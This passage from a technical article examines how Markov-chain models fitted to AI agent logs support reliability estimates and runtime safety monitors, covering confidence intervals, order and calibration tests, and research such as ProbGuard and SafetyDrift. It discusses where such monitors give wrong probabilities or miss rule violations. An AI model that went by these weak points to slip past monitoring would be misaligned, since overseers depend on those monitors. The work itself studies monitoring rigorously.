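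For driving, the factor was between 10^7 and 10^8, because the car moves from one state to any other with a probability below 1 in 100,000. At the lower end, the formula gives at least 5.5 × 10^15 visits to each state, which would take more than 17 million years at ten recorded states a second. Wang and colleagues therefore settled for the guarantee on one property when they returned to raw frequencies for driving. They report 185 to 1,016 traces for this guarantee. The formula gives at most 185, and they do not explain the higher numbers.

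The weaker guarantee also doesn't cover everything a runtime monitor needs, because Bazille and colleagues prove it for the probability from the start of a run, and a monitor mostly uses probabilities from later states. A log of 185 runs may contain only a few visits to the relevant state.

In the experiments, ProbGuard learned each chain from just 30 traces per household task or driving scenario, too few for either guarantee to cover the published monitors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether a monitor could give useful warnings with little data. A monitor can give useful warnings without accurate probabilities, but an operator shouldn't read much into the difference between a computed risk of 10% and one of 20%. With 30 runs, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of 25 percentage points even in the risk computed at the start of a run.

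A team can also seek a guarantee for the alarm instead of the chain. *Learn then Bet* (2026) proves PAC bounds for language-model agents on how often a learned monitor raises a false alarm and how often it misses a failure. It uses the same traces to learn the monitor and calibrate it.

### Intervals for one row of the table

Few teams can collect 155,000 runs, so it is more practical to report the uncertainty of each estimate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* does this in two ways. The state "patch, tests fail" illustrates both, since 150 of the coding agent's 400 visits to it led to "tests pass".

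One method combines the uniform prior behind add-one smoothing with the counts, which gives a Dirichlet distribution over the probabilities in the row. Each probability then has a Beta distribution, whose two parameters are the smoothed count of that outcome and the total smoothed count of the other outcomes. With five possible outcomes, the distribution for "tests pass" is Beta(151, 254), and its middle 95% runs from 33% to 42%. Failure followed 50 of the visits, so its distribution is Beta(51, 354), and its middle 95% runs from 9.5% to 16%.

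In states with few visits, this interval depends heavily on the prior. In the earlier example, a state had seven possible outcomes and four visits, all followed by success. The distribution for its success probability is Beta(5, 6), with an interval from 19% to 74%, which excludes the observed rate of 100%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses no prior, runs from 40% to 100%.

The other method is the bootstrap. A program draws 200 runs at random from the 200 in the log, allowing repeats, and recomputes the probabilities. It does this many times, often 1,000 or more, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Because it draws whole runs, visits from the same run stay together.

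This makes a difference in the alternative log described earlier, in which 130 runs passed the tests one step after first failing them and 50 others got stuck and failed. For the move to "tests pass", the bootstrap interval is about 31% to 45%, while the Dirichlet interval is still 33% to 42% because it depends only on the counts. A bootstrap interval much wider than the Dirichlet interval suggests that visits in the same run are not independent.

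In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, the Dirichlet and bootstrap intervals agreed closely, with median widths of about 11 and 10 percentage points respectively. The widest interval spanned 34 points. Close agreement is expected here because the traces were synthetic and came from Markov chains. Repeating the clustering for every resample widened the intervals, because the states depend on which runs are in the log.

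Engineers can bootstrap any query by rebuilding the chain from each resample of the runs and rerunning the query. For the coding agent's eventual success, this gives an interval of about 58% to 72%, close to the Clopper–Pearson interval. The bootstrap fails for events that are missing from the log. Every resample of 30 safe runs contains only safe runs, so without smoothing the interval for the risk would be 0% to 0%.

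### Interval models in Storm

Storm can compute a range for the answer that reflects the uncertainty in every transition. The engineer divides the 5% risk equally among the uncertain transitions and computes an interval for each. The coding agent's table has eight uncertain transitions, so each interval is allowed a 0.625% risk of missing the true value, and the chance that at least one misses is no more than 5%. Storm then finds the lowest and highest answers over all the chains that fit inside the intervals.

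The choice of interval matters a great deal. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals for this purpose because they are typically narrower than Hoeffding's. The difference is large for the coding agent's 200 runs:

| Method | Eventual success |
|---|---|
| Interval chain, Hoeffding | 37% to 92% |
| Interval chain, Clopper–Pearson | 47% to 79% |
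| Counting runs, Clopper–Pearson | 58% to 72% |

The interval chains give wider ranges because they allow every transition to take its least favorable value at once. Counting is therefore better for this question. Interval chains are more useful for questions that the log can't answer directly, such as the effect of an untried fallback tool. They also don't need smoothing to account for moves that the log doesn't contain. If a direct move from "no patch" to "tests pass" is possible but never occurred in 400 visits, its interval runs from 0% to about 1.5%.

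*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probability intervals make monitors safer. The researchers used simulated systems with known probabilities, including an aircraft landing near ground traffic and two robots that could collide. The monitors saw only noisy observations of the true state, so the researchers learned hidden Markov models, which include this noise. One kind of monitor used single estimated probabilities, and the other used intervals and reported the highest risk compatible with them.

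In a typical benchmark with two robots, the single-probability monitor underestimated the risk for almost half of the test traces, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. Most of the underestimates were small. However, in a system designed to include some very rarely visited regions, the single-probability monitor rated some high-risk traces as low-risk. The interval monitor gave more cautious estimates there because its intervals for rarely visited states stayed wide. Its false-alarm rate remained close to that of an ideal monitor that used the true probabilities.

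Skurka and colleagues also directed new simulations toward situations where the computed risk was still uncertain. In one benchmark, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two-thirds as many states. A team with a coding agent could try something similar by saving snapshots of rare situations and restarting the agent from them. It could use those runs to estimate what happens next, but not how often the situations occur.

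None of the benchmarks used a language-model agent. The method's intervals shrink toward the true probabilities as the data grows without limit, but Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that the way it updates the intervals rules out a PAC guarantee.

### Checking after every batch

Teams often recompute a confidence interval after each batch of logged runs and stop once it is narrow enough, which can invalidate the stated confidence. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the sample size is chosen in advance, but a team that checks repeatedly has many chances to stop when the interval misses it. Kueffner and colleagues found this error in most of the published methods for learning MDPs that they reviewed, and showed that it invalidates the methods' proofs of correctness.

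ProbGuard's learning algorithm has the same problem. It rechecks its bound after every new trace, and the bound depends on the estimated probabilities, so when sampling stops depends partly on the data. The 30-trace experiments avoided the problem by fixing the number of traces.

The simplest solution is to choose the number of runs in advance, such as the 185 from Hoeffding's inequality. A team that wants to check as it goes can divide the allowed risk of error among the checks, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. By the tenth check, this raises the requirement from 185 runs to 532. Confidence sequences are more efficient. They are series of intervals that all contain the true value with the stated confidence, however often the team checks and whenever it stops. Kueffner and colleagues' implementation needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best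 method, though they too tested it on standard models, not language-model agents.

### What more runs cannot correct

Logging more runs doesn't correct an interval chain whose states violate the Markov property. In the alternative log, 32.5% of visits to "patch, tests fail" were followed by eventual success. The interval chain gives a probability between 58% and 83%, because it uses only the transition counts and assumes the Markov property. With 100 times as many runs in the same proportions, the range would narrow to between 71% and 73%, still far above 32.5%. Wang and colleagues likewise say that their guarantees don't cover errors caused by a poor choice of predicates.

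The 185-run guarantee for eventual success from the start requires independent runs, but not the Markov property. Suppose the coding agent's 200 runs were ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, and the agent always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the others. The log would contain only 20 independent observations about new tasks, and the error would be 30 percentage points instead of 9.6. In this case, a bootstrap should resample whole tasks.

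The guarantee also applies only to future runs with the same language model, tools and mix of tasks. If the team replaces the language model, even a guarantee based on 18,445 runs of the old agent does not apply to the new one.

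## Testing whether the fitted model describes the agent

The coding agent's table can't show whether the chain is wrong, because the alternative log described earlier has the same transition counts. Engineers therefore have to compare the chain directly with the runs.

The comparison is fairest on held-out runs, which were not used to choose the states or estimate the probabilities. As with the bootstrap, holding out whole tasks is better than holding out single runs. A team that changes the model's states after seeing the test results needs new runs for the next test.

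### First-order and second-order chains

The chains so far are first-order, meaning that they predict the next state from the current state alone. A second-order chain also uses the previous state. If the Markov property holds, adding the previous state should improve the predictions only by chance.

Suppose that the 20 failed runs in the alternative log that once passed the tests did so after the third of their six steps in "patch, tests fail". The 400 visits to that state then divide like this:

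| Previous state | Visits | Stayed | Tests pass | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 180 | 50 | 130 | 0 |
| Patch, tests fail | 200 | 130 | 20 | 50 |
| Tests pass | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The chain's 37.5% chance of passing the tests is an average of 72%, 10% and 0%.

TraceToChain makes this comparison with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The fit is the log-likelihood ℓ, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the moves that happened. A second-order chain always fits its own training data at least as well as a first-order one, because it has more probabilities to adjust. The program therefore computes

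Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

where k is the number of probabilities that can vary freely and the subscripts give the order. It keeps the first-order chain if Δ is positive.

For the visits in the table, ℓ₁ is −389.7 and ℓ₂ is −277.7. Each row has three possible outcomes and therefore two free probabilities. The first-order chain has two free probabilities in total, and the second-order chain has six. Δ is −2 × 112 + 2 × 4 = −216, so the first-order chain clearly fails the test.

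AIC also selects a second-order model with four extra parameters about 9% of the time even when the first-order chain is correct, and more data doesn't reduce this rate. *Information-theoretic analysis of temporal dependence in discrete stochastic processes* (2025) notes that AIC is inconsistent for this reason, while the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is consistent. BIC replaces AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter with the logarithm of the number of observations.

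Tests on large logs can detect even trivial dependence. *Predictability and Statistical Memory in Classical Sonatas and Quartets* (2025) notes that a likelihood-ratio test favors second-order models more often for long pieces of music than for short ones. An engineer should therefore check how much the probabilities differ between rows, as well as the test result.

A related check compares the chain's two-step probabilities with the frequencies in the log. The chain gives a 19% chance of going from "patch, tests fail" to "tests pass" in exactly two steps (0.5 × 0.375). In the alternative log, this happened after 20 of the 400 visits, or 5%. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applied this kind of test, along with BIC, to hidden states inferred from language models' written reasoning. First-order models mostly performed best on those sequences, but they are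 not tool logs.

Both checks can miss the effect of older history. Suppose an agent alternates between the states "edit" and "tests fail", and its edits get worse after the fifth attempt. The state before "tests fail" is always "edit", so a second-order chain predicts no better than a first-order one. To detect this, an engineer has to split the visits by attempt number, as in the earlier check on predicates.

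### Times to success

The next test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, checks whether the chain predicts how many steps successful runs take. It compares the predicted and observed cumulative curves, which show the share of successes that occur within each number of steps. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves.

In the alternative log, all 130 successes come at the fourth step. The chain predicts only 45% of successes by then, so the gap is 55 percentage points. With 130 successes, a gap of about 12 points is enough to reject the chain at the usual 5% level. With 20 successes, the gap must be about 30 points, so a chain fitted to a small log can pass because the test is weak. The standard KS test also assumes a continuous quantity, but step counts are whole numbers, which makes the test less likely to reject.

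TraceToChain uses only successful runs for the observed curve and conditions the chain's curve on success, so the test can't detect a wrong success rate. For example, the earlier three-state agent succeeds with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.1 at each step. An agent with these two probabilities swapped would also leave the working state with probability 0.3 per step, so its successful runs would have the same distribution of lengths. But the first agent eventually succeeds in 67% of its runs, and the second in 33%.

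The test can reveal some changes during a run. A chain uses the same probabilities at step 2 and step 40, so *Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests that a mismatch in timing may mean the chance of finishing changes as the run proceeds. In that case, the team should divide the log into segments before pooling the counts.

TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both AIC and the KS test. If the chain fails either one, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends segmenting the traces, changing the features or using a richer model, and reporting no reliability figures in the meantime. One richer model is the hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved condition of the agent influences what happens. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) proposes one for language models whose reliability depends on earlier interactions.

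### Success within a step limit

Comparing step-bounded reliability can detect a wrong success rate because the comparison includes failed runs. For each limit d, the engineer computes the chain's probability of success within d steps and the share of held-out runs that succeeded within d steps. The error is the largest difference between the two over all limits.

If the held-out runs followed the pattern of the alternative log, the largest gap would be at four steps, where the chain gives 29% and the runs give 65%. Sampling error can't explain this 36-point gap, because with 200 independent held-out runs, the observed curve stays within 9.6 percentage points of the true one at all step limits at once, with 95% confidence.

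The agreement is less informative at high step limits, where the chain largely reproduces the success rate of the runs it was fitted to. An engineer who wants to use the chain for higher step limits can test it more strictly by cutting the training runs off at 20 steps, fitting the chain to the shortened runs, and predicting success within 50 steps.

The curve also averages over tasks, so it can be accurate even when some tasks are easy and others hopeless. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* offers a way to check for such differences when the log has repeated attempts at each task. If the coding agent's attempts were independent, two attempts at the same task would both succeed 42% of the time (0.65²). A much higher observed share, such as 60%, would suggest that the tasks vary in difficulty.

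### Predictions made partway through a run

A chain can pass all the tests above and still give a monitor the wrong probabilities mid-run. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open the right file or the wrong one, then edits it, runs the tests and finishes. It succeeds if and only if it opened the right file. The state "running tests" doesn't record which file the agent edited, so the chain gives a 50% chance of success from there in every run.

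A second-order chain does no better, because the state before "running tests" is always "editing". The chain matches the runs in timing, since every success comes at the fourth step, and in the success rate of 50%. But it also gives a 50% chance of success just after the agent has opened a file, when the outcome is already certain. To discover this, the engineer must count how many of the held-out runs that passed through each state later succeeded. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match these frequencies.

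An engineer who checks the chain's predictions only on first visits to a state can miss errors. In the alternative log, 180 runs entered "patch, tests fail" for the first time, and 130 of them (72.2%) succeeded, exactly as the chain predicts. But the chain is wrong about the 50 runs that stayed there for a second step. Grouping the predictions by state and by step number reveals this error.

Correct probabilities for single steps aren't enough either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proves that step-level confidence can be perfectly calibrated while the product over a run is wrong. Suppose a run succeeds only if two steps both succeed, and each step succeeds half of the time. Multiplying gives 25%, but the true figure is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if each succeeds only when the other fails.

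Even this check covers only the kinds of run in the held-out set. If the success label is wrong, it is wrong in those runs too, so none of the four comparisons will reveal the error.

### TraceToChain's validation on generated traces

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests its acceptance rule on traces whose origin is known. The rule accepted all 30 collections of 300 traces from a first-order chain. Another 15 collections came from a second-order chain. AIC rejected all 15, but the KS test rejected none, so timing alone is a poor check for dependence on states before the current one.

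The dependence was strong in all 15 collections, with Δ between −1,540 and −1,310, so the experiment doesn't show how often AIC would detect a weaker one. Thirty acceptances out of 30 are also compatible with a false rejection rate of up to 9.5%.

The rule also accepted seven collections of 500 traces sampled from fitted chains. The paper presents this as a check of internal consistency, since such traces are Markov by construction.

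The main study uses the seven synthetic sets mentioned earlier, each with 400 traces and named after an agent framework such as ReAct or Reflexion. TraceToChain chose its states and estimated its probabilities from 200 traces in each set, and the other 200 served only for testing. About 5% of the traces were cut off before they ended. The results on the test halves were good:

| Measure | Result over the seven sets |
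|---|---|
| Largest gap in the timing of successes | 0.017 to 0.047 |
| Smallest KS p-value | 0.776 |
| Largest error in step-bounded reliability, up to 50 steps | 0.053 |
| Median of the seven reliability errors | 0.048 |

With 200 test runs, sampling noise alone could produce an error of 0.053, even for a perfect chain. But these traces also came from true first-order chains. The study shows that the program can recover a chain from traces that a chain generated but, as the paper acknowledges, provides no evidence that agents behave like chains.

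The paper leaves tests on logs from τ-bench and SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, for future work. It explains that the features of each step in such logs first need stable definitions.

The paper also ranks seven frameworks by eventual success, from 45% for Toolformer down to 5.8% for ReAct. As the paper says, this ranking is only illustrative. Its chains come from published summaries of MAST, a collection of failures in multi-agent systems, and not from step-by-step logs. They also evidently differ from the chains described under the same names in another of the paper's tables. That table lists, for each of six ReAct states, the probability of leaving for success and for failure. Any chain with those exit probabilities would succeed between 29% and 51% of the time. For Reflexion, the same calculation gives 55% to 82%, compared with 7% in the ranking.

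### Replay fitness on real logs

Cho and colleagues provide the most evidence from real logs. Their main measure of fit is replay fitness, the average share of a held-out run that the automaton can follow. It was at least 0.997 on all twelve of their datasets.

Replay fitness measures whether the automaton contains a move, not whether the move has the right probability. If an engineer changed the coding agent's probability of passing the tests from 37.5% to 1%, every run would replay as before. The coding agent's table and the alternative log both give a fitness of 1. Cho and colleagues found that fitness alone was no better than chance at separating successful runs from failed ones.

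The measure is still useful as a first check. Low fitness on new runs means the agent is making moves that have zero probability in the chain, so the chain's reachability probabilities cannot be trusted until someone finds out why.

Cho and colleagues also used replay to compare language models. The customer-service benchmark tau2-bench has runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same tasks. For each set of tasks, a single automaton replayed all four models' runs with a fitness of 1.000, but Cho and colleagues had built it from the runs of all four, so it already contained each model's usual moves.

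Building the automaton from one model's runs and replaying another model's runs on it is a better test of transfer. Average fitness in this test was 0.962 for airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecoms. The models seem to share most of their possible moves, which Cho and colleagues attribute mainly to the tools, tasks and prompts. But they add that the transition probabilities differ. Model checking requires those probabilities, so a team that switches language models has to estimate them again, though it may be able to keep its states.

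### How much history real agents use

Next-step prediction is a stricter test because it scores the model's probabilities. In the SWE-agent figures given earlier, the last activity supplied most of the information. The same is true of Cho and colleagues' five datasets, where uncertainty about the next activity averaged 2.44 bits without context, 0.93 given the last activity, and 0.73 with their best model, which used up to seven activities.

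The remaining dependence on earlier activities is still large enough for the first-order chain to fail an order test. In SWE-agent's logs, the estimated uncertainty fell from 1.06 bits with one previous activity to 0.80 with two and 0.79 with three. Cho and colleagues don't report an AIC comparison, but their figures allow a rough one. A gain of 0.26 bits per step over about 139,000 training steps contributes around −50,000 to Δ. Their automaton has 51 moves, with at most 15 out of any state, so a second-order version has fewer than 1,000 probabilities and the penalty is below 2,000. Both AIC and BIC would reject the first-order chain by a wide margin.

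The estimates for Mind2Web, a web-browsing dataset, show the limits of this method. They rise from 0.74 bits with one activity to 0.79 with two, although true uncertainty can't increase when more is known. With only 500 runs, a difference this small may be estimation error.

The appendix also contains a comparison with an LSTM, a small neural network that read up to 50 earlier activities. These are the shares of next activities that each model predicted correctly, on test sets of the same size:

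| Dataset | Last activity only | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 65.7% | 85.0% |
| tau2-bench, airline | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 72.6% | 80.7% |
| tau2-bench, telecoms | 61.8% | 81.2% |

The LSTM received only the names of activities, so its advantage must come from the longer history. Cho and colleagues write that it stayed within 0.05 bits of their best simpler model on every shared dataset, but their tables show a gap of 0.18 bits for SWE-agent (0.51 and 0.69). On SWE-smith, the LSTM did worse, with 86% accuracy compared with 100% for predictions from the last activity alone. A perfect score is hard to reconcile with the 0.64 bits of uncertainty they report for the same chain, so it probably reflects some difference in the test.

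Cho and colleagues also found that the mix of activities changes during a run. In SWE-smith, the entropy of this mix is 2.17 bits in the early phase, 1.45 in the middle and 1.72 late. A chain with fixed transition probabilities can also produce such changes, because it starts in one state and its distribution over states spreads out from there. Estimating the transition probabilities separately for early and late steps would test directly whether they change.

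Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested Markov order on a real agent in *SafetyDrift*. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 office and technical tasks in a simulated environment, collected 357 traces, and reduced each step to one of five risk levels. A first-order chain predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time, a second-order chain 81.6% and a third-order chain 83.6%. A chi-squared test rejected the first-order chain (p < 0.001).

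They kept it anyway, because a second-order monitor performed identically on the 72 test runs. Both versions caught 36 of 38 violations and raised 4 false alarms in 34 safe runs. Keeping it is reasonable for an alarm, which only has to put each run on the right side of a threshold, but these results don't show that the probabilities are accurate. Their chain predicts that every run will eventually break the rules, whereas 186 of the 357 did (52%). The chain has no state for a finished task, so it treats an agent that completes its work safely as if the agent carried on. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore advise using probabilities within a limited number of steps.

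Memory of this kind also appears in conversations with language models, not only in tool use. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that the last turn had the strongest influence on whether a behavior recurred, but the two turns before it also had a noticeable effect.

### Calibration on real logs

The closest published checks of mid-run probabilities on real logs test predictors that are not Markov chains. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a model to predict success from unfinished runs and tested it on new tasks. It stopped a run once the predicted probability of success was above 90% or below 10%. If the predicted probabilities were accurate, at least 90% of these decisions should have been right. On the tool-calling benchmark BFCLv3, 90% were right, but on tau2-bench only 84% were. On a third benchmark, AgentClinic, the predictions were close to chance at every threshold.

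*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tests how well a predictor of run outcomes works on a new agent. The audit used 4,989 runs by ten language models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, and a predictor based on the design in *EarlyEval* (2026). Cao trained the predictor without the runs of the model under test, then compared its confidence with the actual outcomes at the point where that confidence reached 95%.

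Most differences between models were small. But for GPT-5 mini, confidence in success exceeded the actual success rate by a median of 14 percentage points, and for Claude Opus 4.6, confidence in failure was 11 points too high. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the training models, the sample of tasks and the stopping threshold. An average over all ten models would have mostly hidden them, so a team should check calibration for each agent it plans to monitor.

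## Why varied tasks, history and new behaviour break the model

The tests in the previous section can show that a chain is wrong, but they rarely show why. Engineers need to know why because the remedy depends on the cause. For example, restarting with an empty context may help an agent misled by its own mistakes, but it won't help one whose task is impossible.

### Tasks of different difficulty

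Suppose half of an agent's tasks are solvable. Each attempt at a solvable task succeeds with probability 0.5. After each attempt at an unsolvable task, the agent gives up with probability 0.25. In both cases, the agent otherwise tries again. If no predicate distinguishes the two kinds of task, the model has a single working state besides success and failure.

A run takes two attempts on average if the task is solvable and four if it isn't, so the average is three. Half of the runs succeed, so the fitted probabilities of success and of giving up are both 1/6 per attempt. The chain therefore gives a 50% chance of eventual success, which is correct at the start of a run. It gives the same 50% after any number of failed attempts, because the run is still in the same state.

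The true chance falls because runs on solvable tasks end sooner. After n attempts, a fraction 0.5ⁿ of the solvable runs and 0.75ⁿ of the unsolvable ones are still going. The share of solvable tasks among them is 0.5ⁿ / (0.5ⁿ + 0.75ⁿ), or 1 / (1 + 1.5ⁿ). Since every solvable task eventually succeeds, this share is also the chance of success:

| Attempts without an ending | Fitted chain | True chance of success |
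|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 50% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 50% | 1.7% |

An operator who wanted to stop runs with less than a 20% chance of success should stop after four attempts, but with this chain they would never stop any. The agent doesn't get worse during a run, since its chance of success on each attempt stays at 50% or zero.

The earlier check with repeated attempts at each task reveals the problem. Two runs on separately chosen tasks both succeed with probability 0.25, but two runs on the same task both succeed with probability 0.5. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives the general rule. Let p be the success probability on a particular task, let R be its average over tasks, and suppose that runs on the same task are independent of each other. Then

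pass^k = E[pᵏ] ≥ Rᵏ and pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − R)ᵏ,

where E means the average over tasks. For two or more runs, the two sides are equal only if p is the same for every task. In the example, five runs on one task all succeed 50% of the time, while R⁵ is 3%. At least one succeeds 50% of the time as well, while the formula for independent runs gives 97%.

For two runs, the gap between E[p²] and R² is the variance of p between tasks. Squaring each task's observed success rate overestimates E[p²] on average, because the observed rate varies by chance. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) instead uses the standard unbiased estimate, y(y − 1) / (n(n − 1)) for a task with y successes in n runs. For three successes in five runs, this gives 0.30, compared with 0.36 for the square.

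Published results show large gaps of this kind. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on retail tasks and in all eight runs on 25% of tasks. Independent runs would give only 1.9% for the second figure, although the paper presents the 25% as a sign of unreliability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports a similar pattern in software tasks from the evaluation organization METR. When a model ran the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

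A gap shows that runs of the same task share something. This could be the task's difficulty, but *Measuring the Unmeasurable* also mentions shared prompt templates and cached data.

### What a falling failure rate can mean

Mixed difficulty has also complicated a debate about how agents fail on long tasks. METR records how often agents complete tasks and how long each task takes a person. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that these data fit a constant chance of failure per minute of human time. On this model, an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The model is a Markov chain with one working state and time measured in human minutes instead of steps. Ord warned in a footnote that mixing easier and harder tasks would make the failure rate appear to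 fall even if it was constant within each task.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Fits of a more flexible curve, the Weibull, had suggested a falling rate for every model. The curve's shape parameter is 1 when the rate is constant and below 1 when it falls, and the estimates clustered around 0.6. But when Zhao simulated tasks of varied difficulty, each with a constant failure rate, the same kind of fit gave 0.53. Varied difficulty alone can therefore produce estimates as low as those for real agents.

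Zhao also proved that a Weibull curve fitted to one result per task can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate and found signs of a rising one for several of the strongest models, though these signs depend on assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data. Analyses of the same tasks have now supported constant, falling and rising failure rates, so a curve of success against task length isn't a reliable guide to how the failure rate changes during a single run.

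### Adding difficulty to the model

The most direct remedy is to add a predicate for difficulty, if something known at the start of a run predicts it. The type of work is one candidate. On the longer tasks in Khanal and colleagues' benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 68% of web research runs but 12% of software runs, so a chain that pooled them would give a badly wrong success rate for both.

The time a person would need for a task is another candidate, but its usefulness depends on the kind of task. Nguyen and Fithian found that it strongly predicts difficulty on METR's software tasks. But in Khanal and colleagues' benchmark, some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls.

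An imperfect predicate leaves much of the problem unsolved. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of each kind of task in the earlier example. For tasks labelled solvable, the new chain gives an 80% chance of success throughout the run, but the true chance after five failed attempts is 35%.

The number of failed attempts is often more useful because the agent's own results provide evidence about the task. With separate states for zero to four failed attempts and one state for five or more, the chain would correctly give an 11.6% chance of success after five, but it would give the same figure after ten, when the true chance is 1.7%. The estimate also needs a lot of data, since only about 27 of 200 runs would reach five failed attempts and about three of those would succeed. The exact 95% interval for three successes in 27 runs is 2% to 29%.

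A mixture model handles the example better. It has one chain for each kind of task and uses the results so far to update the probability that the current task is of each kind. With the right two chains, it would reproduce the true column in the table. But the fitting program has to infer which runs involve the same kind of task, and engineers have to choose the number of kinds. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* lists mixture chains as future work.

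### Earlier steps in the context window

Logs with only one run per task can't show whether tasks vary in difficulty or the agent gets worse with each attempt. Suppose all tasks are equally hard, but the agent's chance of success falls from 25% on the first attempt to 20% on the second and 5.8% on the sixth, while its chance of giving up rises from 12.5% to 22% over the same attempts. With suitable values in between, this agent would produce exactly the same distribution of logs as the mixture of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

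Two experiments would show whether the agent is getting worse or the tasks vary in difficulty. If the agent is getting worse, two runs on the same task would both succeed 25% of the time, not 50%, and restarting it with an empty context after five failed attempts would return its chance of success to 50%. If the tasks vary in difficulty, its chance after the restart would still be 11.6%.

Language-model agents can get worse as they run, because the context they read at each step usually contains their earlier mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested directly whether earlier errors cause later ones. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. In each turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the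 best model in their main test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

The researchers then rewrote the conversation history, inserting wrong answers at a chosen rate, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was often lower than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, but they also got worse when it contained errors. Task difficulty can't explain the result, because the researchers controlled the history.

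An exception was the Qwen3 models with reasoning enabled, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the correct answer instead of continuing a pattern. Another possible reason is that the history omitted their earlier reasoning. These are 2025 models, so a team using a newer one would need to repeat the test to know whether the effect is present.

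Sinha and colleagues also looked for this pattern in annotated failures from more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that 20% of failures resemble it on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on the household benchmark ALFWorld. This evidence is weaker. They searched for descriptions of repeated or compounding mistakes, but an agent may also repeat a mistake because it has no better option.

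### The same step in a longer task

Reasoning didn't prevent a different effect of context on Qwen3-8B in Zhao's experiments. The model received a starting digit and two lists of coefficients, and had to calculate a chain of values, each depending on the one before. Zhao gave it the same 100 problems at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps, with eight runs at each length. The first 24 steps were identical in both versions.

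In the first experiment, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. In a repeat with different sampling settings, most of the extra failures occurred near the end of the shared steps. The failure rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short task and 13.4% in the long one. The effect was larger for the second model, gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate over the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

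Longer lists in the prompt were the largest single cause of the higher failure rates in both models, although they added only 144 tokens on Qwen3-8B. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct value, its failure rates fell back to about those of the short task.

These results suggest that extrapolating a chain to longer tasks is unreliable. A chain with a constant error rate, fitted to the 24-step runs of the first experiment, predicts that about 76% of 48-step runs will be correct throughout, but Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% were. The state "correct so far" has different transition probabilities in the two tasks. Both tasks were arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect in agent logs is still unknown.

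Zhao recommends recording whether a run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. With a log of abstract states, the team can easily run a similar check by comparing the row for "patch, tests fail" during the first ten steps of short and long tasks. If the rows differ, the state needs to include task length, or each group needs its own chain.

### Success rates on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models as tool-using agents on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs. Average success with the standard agent loop fell from 76% on tasks that take people at most five minutes to 52% on tasks that take them at least two hours.

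They argue that success falls faster on longer tasks than it would if errors were independent. If long tasks contain four times as many steps as short ones, independence would turn Qwen3 30B's 76% success rate on short tasks into 33% on long ones. The observed rate was 22%. They conclude that errors are positively correlated, because a confused agent tends to stay confused.

Their own data give this conclusion little support. The same calculation, applied to all ten models, underestimates the success rate on long tasks for eight of them. DeepSeek V3, for example, succeeded 85% of the time, compared with a prediction of 74%. On medium tasks, which the calculation treats as twice as long as short ones, six of the ten did worse than predicted, though one only barely.

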